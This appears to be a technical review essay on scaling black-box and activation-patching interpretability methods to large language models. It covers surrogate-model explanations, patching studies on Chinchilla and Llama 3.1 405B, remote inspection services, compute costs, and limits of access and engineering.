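Different language models often respond to the same prompt in similar ways. In *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) therefore run all the masks on a small, cheaper model and present the resulting LIME or KernelSHAP scores as an explanation of a large, expensive one. They estimate that explaining 50 prompts directly on GPT-4o, with 1,000 masks each, would take 50,000 queries and cost more than $100.

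The small model may react to different words, so they check it in two ways. The first check happens once for each task. For a sample of prompts on which both models give the same answer, they compute two explanations, one from each model, and measure how often each explanation correctly predicts the large model's answer to masked prompts. Calling these shares q_small and q_large, they compute for every prompt

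d = q_small − 0.9 × q_large

If the 95% confidence interval for the average of d lies entirely above zero, the small model has reached at least 90% of the direct explanation's accuracy and passes. If the interval lies entirely below zero, it fails. Otherwise the procedure adds another prompt, up to 50, and rejects the small model if the result is still unclear. The second check compares the two models' answers on each new prompt. If they differ, the user computes a direct explanation from the large model.

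The tests used film-review sentences, multiple-choice questions in five school subjects, and short factual questions. Between 94% and 100% of the small models that passed the first check were good enough, depending on the task and method. This is reassuring, because recomputing the interval after each prompt and stopping at the first clear result raises the chance of error above the nominal 5%. The check was strict enough that, with LIME, it also rejected between a fifth and a quarter of the small models that were good enough.

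For GPT-4o, Liu and colleagues report explanations with more than 90% of the accuracy of direct ones at 9.5% of the cost. The 9.5% matches their average result only if running the small model on one's own hardware counts as free. If the user pays for the small model through an interface, the average cost rises to 12.6% with the best small models. The saving also varies by task. On the multiple-choice questions, the cost was about 18% of the direct cost even with a free small model, partly because the two models disagreed more often. For GPT-4o mini, which is much cheaper than GPT-4o, explaining the film-review sentences with a paid small model still cost about a third as much as explaining them directly.

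These percentages include the first check, which needs up to 50 direct explanations from the large model, so the method is worthwhile only for someone with many similar prompts to explain. Liu and colleagues store the large model's outputs and reuse them to test several small models, so trying alternatives takes little extra computation. They also published the outputs for all their masked prompts, so others can compare estimators on them without querying the models again.

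Explanations from Qwen 2.5 7B correctly predicted GPT-4o's answers to 58.6% of masked school chemistry questions, compared with 80.4% for GPT-4o's own explanations. On questions where both models chose the same answer, Qwen's figure rose to 73.4%. Liu and colleagues suggest that questions requiring precise calculation reveal differences between models that general reading questions do not.

Their measure of accuracy, the share of masks for which the surrogate predicts the model's answer, is more lenient than R². If 80% of the masks leave the answer unchanged, a surrogate that always predicts the original answer scores 80%. This helps explain how KernelSHAP can do well in their experiments but have a negative R² in Kang and colleagues' tests.

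Two models can also give the same answer for different reasons. On the altered trolley problem, Llama 3.2 3B was right 11.8% of the time and GPT-4o mini 7.9%, close enough that one would usually have passed the second check as a substitute for the other. But SHAP's most negative scores were for "trolley" in GPT-4o mini and for later words such as "pulling" and "lever" in Llama. Only the first check could detect this difference, and it averages over a task, which can hide individual prompts where the explanations differ.

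Explanations from a small model may still be good enough for practical purposes. Liu and colleagues used them to shorten prompts by removing the lowest-scoring worked examples for as long as GPT-4o kept at least 90% of its performance. On chemistry questions, this removed 41.0% of the examples, compared with 49.2% using GPT-4o's own explanations and 29.0% when removing examples at random. In another test, they added misleading examples until GPT-4o's accuracy fell below 80%, then removed every example with a negative score. On sentiment, accuracy recovered to 94.0% with the small model's explanations, 94.2% with GPT-4o's own, and 87.1% with random removal.

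## What has been run on very large models

Llama 3.1 405B appears to be the largest model with published activation patching results. Researchers have run methods that mask the prompt on larger models, because these methods need only the model's outputs. For example, Malmqvist's KernelSHAP experiment included OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, whose full version has 671 billion parameters. It used about 57,000 masked prompts for each model. The patching studies of large models kept the number of runs low by testing only a few dozen components, or only whole layers.

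### Chinchilla 70B in 2023

Most early patching experiments used models about the size of GPT-2. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how the 70B Chinchilla model picks the right letter in a multiple-choice question. They needed a large model because smaller ones cannot do this. On MMLU, a benchmark of about 16,000 questions, the 70B model chose the right letter 68% of the time, while the 7B version scored 26%, about as good as guessing.

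Chinchilla has 5,120 attention heads and 80 MLPs, so patching each of them once would take 5,200 runs per prompt pair. Lieberum and colleagues avoided most of these runs by screening the components first. The logits are roughly a sum of the components' outputs, so one ordinary forward pass shows how much every component adds directly to each letter's logit:

direct effect = (component's output × output matrix) / scale factor

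The scale factor comes from the model's last normalisation step. The researchers subtracted the average over the four letters, so a component that makes all four equally more likely counts as having no effect, and averaged the results over 128 prompts. 32 heads and 13 MLPs accounted for 80% of the total positive direct effect. When the researchers patched these 45 components together, using activations from a question with a different answer, the model chose that question's letter most of the time.

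The screening step can miss important components. When Lieberum and colleagues patched the 45 components one at a time, the full effects matched the direct effects only loosely. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller full effects, and the researchers had no satisfying explanation for this. Head 18 in layer 24 had an unusually large full effect because later heads use its output to find the right letter. It was on the list only because it also had some direct effect, so the screening would have missed a head that works entirely through other heads. A further search for earlier components gave only preliminary results.

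The study did not examine individual neurons or how the model determines which answer is correct. Even the heads that pick the letter were hard to explain. Lieberum and colleagues suspected that these heads identify "the Nth item in a list", and found that three dimensions of each head's queries and keys were enough to reproduce its behaviour with the labels A to D. With random capital letters as labels, the same three dimensions recovered only a third to a half of the lost performance. The researchers described the results as noisy and sometimes contradictory, and the work as labour-intensive.

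### Llama 3.1 405B on a shared service

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) patched Llama 3.1 405B and two smaller models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5-14B. They gave the models short stories, such as one where Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee, and then asked what one character believes a container holds. They hypothesized that the model labels each person, object and drink as first or second and uses these labels to look up the answer.

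One experiment tested whether the residual stream at the final token already contains the answer or only a label for its position in the story. The right answer to the original prompt is "coffee", the second drink in its story. The other prompt has different drinks, and its right answer is "tea", the first drink in its story. The researchers copied the residual stream at the final token from the other prompt into the original. If the stream already contains the answer, the output should change to "tea". If it contains only the label "first drink", the model should look up the first drink in the original story and answer "beer", which is not the right answer to either prompt.

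In Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers, patches between layers 34 and 52 produced "beer" and patches after layer 56 produced "tea". This is better evidence than a change in a logit difference alone, because a patch that only disrupted the computation would be unlikely to produce "beer" so consistently. The results for the 405B model are in an appendix.

Each experiment used 80 cases that the model answered correctly and patched one layer at a time, which means 10,080 patched runs for 126 layers. At the earlier estimate of two seconds per 1,000-token pass, these runs would take less than 5.6 GPU-hours because the stories are short. Patching every head in the same 80 cases would take up to 30 GPU-days. The main experiments patched the residual stream, or a learned part of it, rather than individual heads or neurons.

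Prakash and colleagues ran the 70B model on two of their own 80-gigabyte A100 GPUs. They ran the 405B model remotely on the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a research service funded by the US National Science Foundation. The 405B version they used stores each parameter in one byte instead of two, which halves the memory needed for the weights. The results for that model strictly apply only to this rounded version.

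Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, explain how the service works:

1. The researcher writes the patching code on an ordinary computer, using a library called NNsight.
2. The library turns the code into a graph of operations, which lists the activations to read, change and return, and sends it to NDIF.
3. NDIF keeps one copy of the model loaded, split across many GPUs. Every GPU receives the whole graph and applies it to its own part of the model.
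4. NDIF returns only the results the researcher asked for, such as a logit difference.

Several people can use the same copy, because each experiment changes only its own run and never the stored weights.

### What laboratories do with their own models

DeepMind could patch Chinchilla because it had the weights. Anthropic has an internal system, Garçon, for inspecting large models remotely. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues note that each user needs a separate copy of the model because Garçon lets users run arbitrary code.

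Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025) introduced attribution graphs, which researchers build from a replacement model to decide what to test. They train this model to imitate the original's MLPs with a large set of features, few of which are active on any one prompt. As in RelP, they hold the attention weights and normalisation factors fixed for the prompt under study. They then use backward passes to compute the strength of every connection, and discard the weak ones.

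The resulting graph is a hypothesis about the original model, and the researchers test parts of it by changing a few groups of features in that model. In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph included features for Texas, and replacing them with features for California changed the answer from Austin to Sacramento. Anthropic has not published the size of Claude 3.5 Haiku, so it is unclear how its size compares with that of the open models. Like RelP, the graphs do not explain why the attention heads attend where they do.

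Researchers can divide the work in a similar way without a replacement model by using attribution patching, which relies on gradients, to find the best candidates and then patching those exactly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a recent overview, also describes this method. The Chinchilla study divided the work similarly but used direct effects instead of gradients.

### Measured times

Most of the available running times come from models far smaller than 405 billion parameters. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed a single patch on a batch of 32 Mary-and-John prompts. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026), a study of how models learn from examples in the prompt, gives times for whole sweeps over the 28 layers of Llama 3.2 3B. In *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, Senthil Kumar (2026) had the model write a new answer after every patch. *Plans Fade Fast* (2026) recorded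 models' activations during household tasks in a text-based game but did not patch them.

| Experiment | Model | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One patch, 32 short prompts together | Llama 3.1 8B | Server with four H100s | 0.34 seconds |
| All layers at one position, all pairs of tasks | Llama 3.2 3B | A100s | About 2 hours |
| The same with several positions | Llama 3.2 3B | A100s | About 4 hours |
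| All layers and three component types, with a new answer each time | Qwen3, 1.7B to 14B | One A100-class GPU | A few hours to about a day per model |
| Recording only, 80 tasks under two conditions | 70B | Eight H200s | 36 GPU-hours |

At the speed in the first row, patching all 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B one at a time would take about six minutes for the whole batch. Loading the model took six seconds, 18 times as long as one patch, so in a quick test loading takes longer than patching.

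The last row allows a rough estimate of the compute needed to patch an agent, a model that acts over many steps. Each recorded attempt took about 13.5 GPU-minutes. If a patched attempt took equally long, testing one patch in each of 80 layers on all 80 tasks would take about 1,440 GPU-hours.

### Why long reasoning multiplies the computation

Many recent models write out thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. A patch that affects the prompt may change this reasoning, so the experimenter has to let the model generate it again.

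If a prompt has 200 tokens and the model adds 4,000 tokens of reasoning, patching only the prompt takes the same number of runs as it would without the reasoning, but each run processes 21 times as many tokens. Patching every position in the reasoning as well takes 21 times as many runs, so a full sweep processes about 440 times as many tokens, before any savings from reusing the part of each run that precedes the patch.

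Senthil Kumar's experiment used a limited version of activation patching on Qwen3 models. The models received instructions such as "use no commas" and answered once with written reasoning and once without. In 215 cases across four models, the answer satisfied a rule in only one of the two modes. For these cases, the experiment copied activations from the successful run's prompt into the failed run, one layer and one component type (attention, MLP or residual stream) at a time. The model then wrote a new answer of up to 4,096 tokens, and a program checked it.

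The models had 28 to 40 layers each, so each case needed 84 to 120 new answers, and the total was between 18,000 and 26,000. Senthil Kumar excluded the 32B model for lack of resources.

The running times are informative, but the patches probably changed almost nothing. According to the templates printed in the paper, the two prompts are identical except that the version without reasoning ends with an empty reasoning block. The patches covered only the positions before this block. Each activation depends only on the text up to its position, so the patches replaced activations with ones that were the same apart from rounding errors.

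Even so, at least one attention or MLP patch restored the rule in 52% of the cases where reasoning had hurt and 31% of those where it had helped. The success rate barely depended on which component was patched. In the 4B model, it was 40.0% for all three component types in the cases where reasoning had helped. Small numerical differences between runs, or a change in the generation settings, would explain this pattern better than information carried by the patches. They would also explain the higher rate where reasoning had hurt, because the model had to write its reasoning again in those cases, which gave a small difference more time to change the answer. Repeating the failed runs without any patch would show how often the rule returns anyway, but these repeats add to the compute needed to study long answers.

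*From Reasoning to Answer* (2025) avoids regenerating the reasoning by using matched clean and corrupted texts that already include it. The study patches activations at the reasoning tokens and measures the effect on the next token of the answer. This takes one forward pass per patch, but it can't show how the patch would have changed the reasoning itself. The pairs are also hard to construct because most of their reasoning tokens differ. The study used distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, which are smaller models trained on its outputs, rather than the full model.

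### Limits on computation

Researchers have so far run the more thorough patching searches on small models. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) used 2,000 prompts for each of two 8B models, 25 times the number of cases in each experiment on Llama 3.1 405B. For a prompt such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they looked for a minimal set of layers that must process the name for the model to answer "German". They fed the remaining layers activations from a prompt about someone else, and skipped as many layers as they could at each step without changing the answer.

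Each test in a search like this depends on the result of the previous one, so the patches cannot all run in parallel. The search found a second set of layers that also worked for 80.1% of the prompts in Llama 3.1 8B and 82.7% in Qwen3 8B. This set was longer and reached deeper into the model. Hochman and colleagues caution that the model may not normally use it. Even so, a single sweep over the layers of a larger model could easily miss this kind of redundancy.

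In *Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026), Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues patched pairs of layers in OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They ran each model without the instruction and inserted activations taken from the end of the instruction in a run that included it. Patching two layers together often did more to restore the right answer than the sum of their separate effects. Llama 3.1 405B has 7,875 pairs of layers, so the same test would take about 4.4 GPU-hours for one 1,000-token prompt. That is practical for a few prompts, so computation alone does not explain why such experiments stop at 7 or 8 billion parameters.

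The largest model in the MIB benchmark from Mueller and colleagues has 8 billion parameters, so researchers who want to compare a new method with existing ones have a reason to stay at that size. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 papers on model internals and found that 60.6% of those since February 2023 used models that scored below 40% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. Much more capable open models were available for part of that period.

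### Limits on access

Commercial interfaces do not return activations or gradients, and do not always return probabilities. Outsiders can therefore mask parts of a closed model's prompts but cannot patch its activations, regardless of their budget or hardware.

The lack of access also limits how well outsiders can check a laboratory's claims. In 2025, Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, altered Claude's activations by steering rather than patching and asked the model whether it noticed anything. Claude reported some of the changes and very rarely reported one that had not happened. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) repeated this experiment on Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B. Both models produced the same pattern, but they also reported altered activations when the researchers had tampered only with the input. Given both explanations to choose from, Llama did little better than chance. The models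 may therefore have detected only that something was unusual. Only someone with access to Claude's activations can test whether the same is true of Claude.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue that companies could offer a service like NDIF for closed models without revealing the weights. This would remove the main obstacle outside researchers face in patching those models.

### Limits on engineering

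With open weights, researchers have access to the model, but they still have to make the patch work when the model is spread over many GPUs. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues put the limit for a well-equipped laboratory at about 70 billion parameters. The largest open models may need several connected servers. A single activation may then be split across GPUs, and the patching code has to change the right piece on each.

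The programs that companies use to run large models quickly don't solve this, because they generally provide no way to read or change activations. DeepMind ran into the same difficulty with Chinchilla. Its researchers had to extensively redesign code they had first written for small models, and needed changes to the company's own language-model software.

Petals, an earlier system that spreads a model over volunteers' computers, can run patching experiments, but it has to send the activations to the researcher's machine and back. NDIF changes them on the server, and was much faster at patching in a direct comparison. Using NDIF was also faster than loading the model on one's own server for models from about 3 billion parameters up to 66 billion, the largest tested. The delay from sending the experiment over the network stayed roughly constant, while the loading time grew with the size of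 the model.
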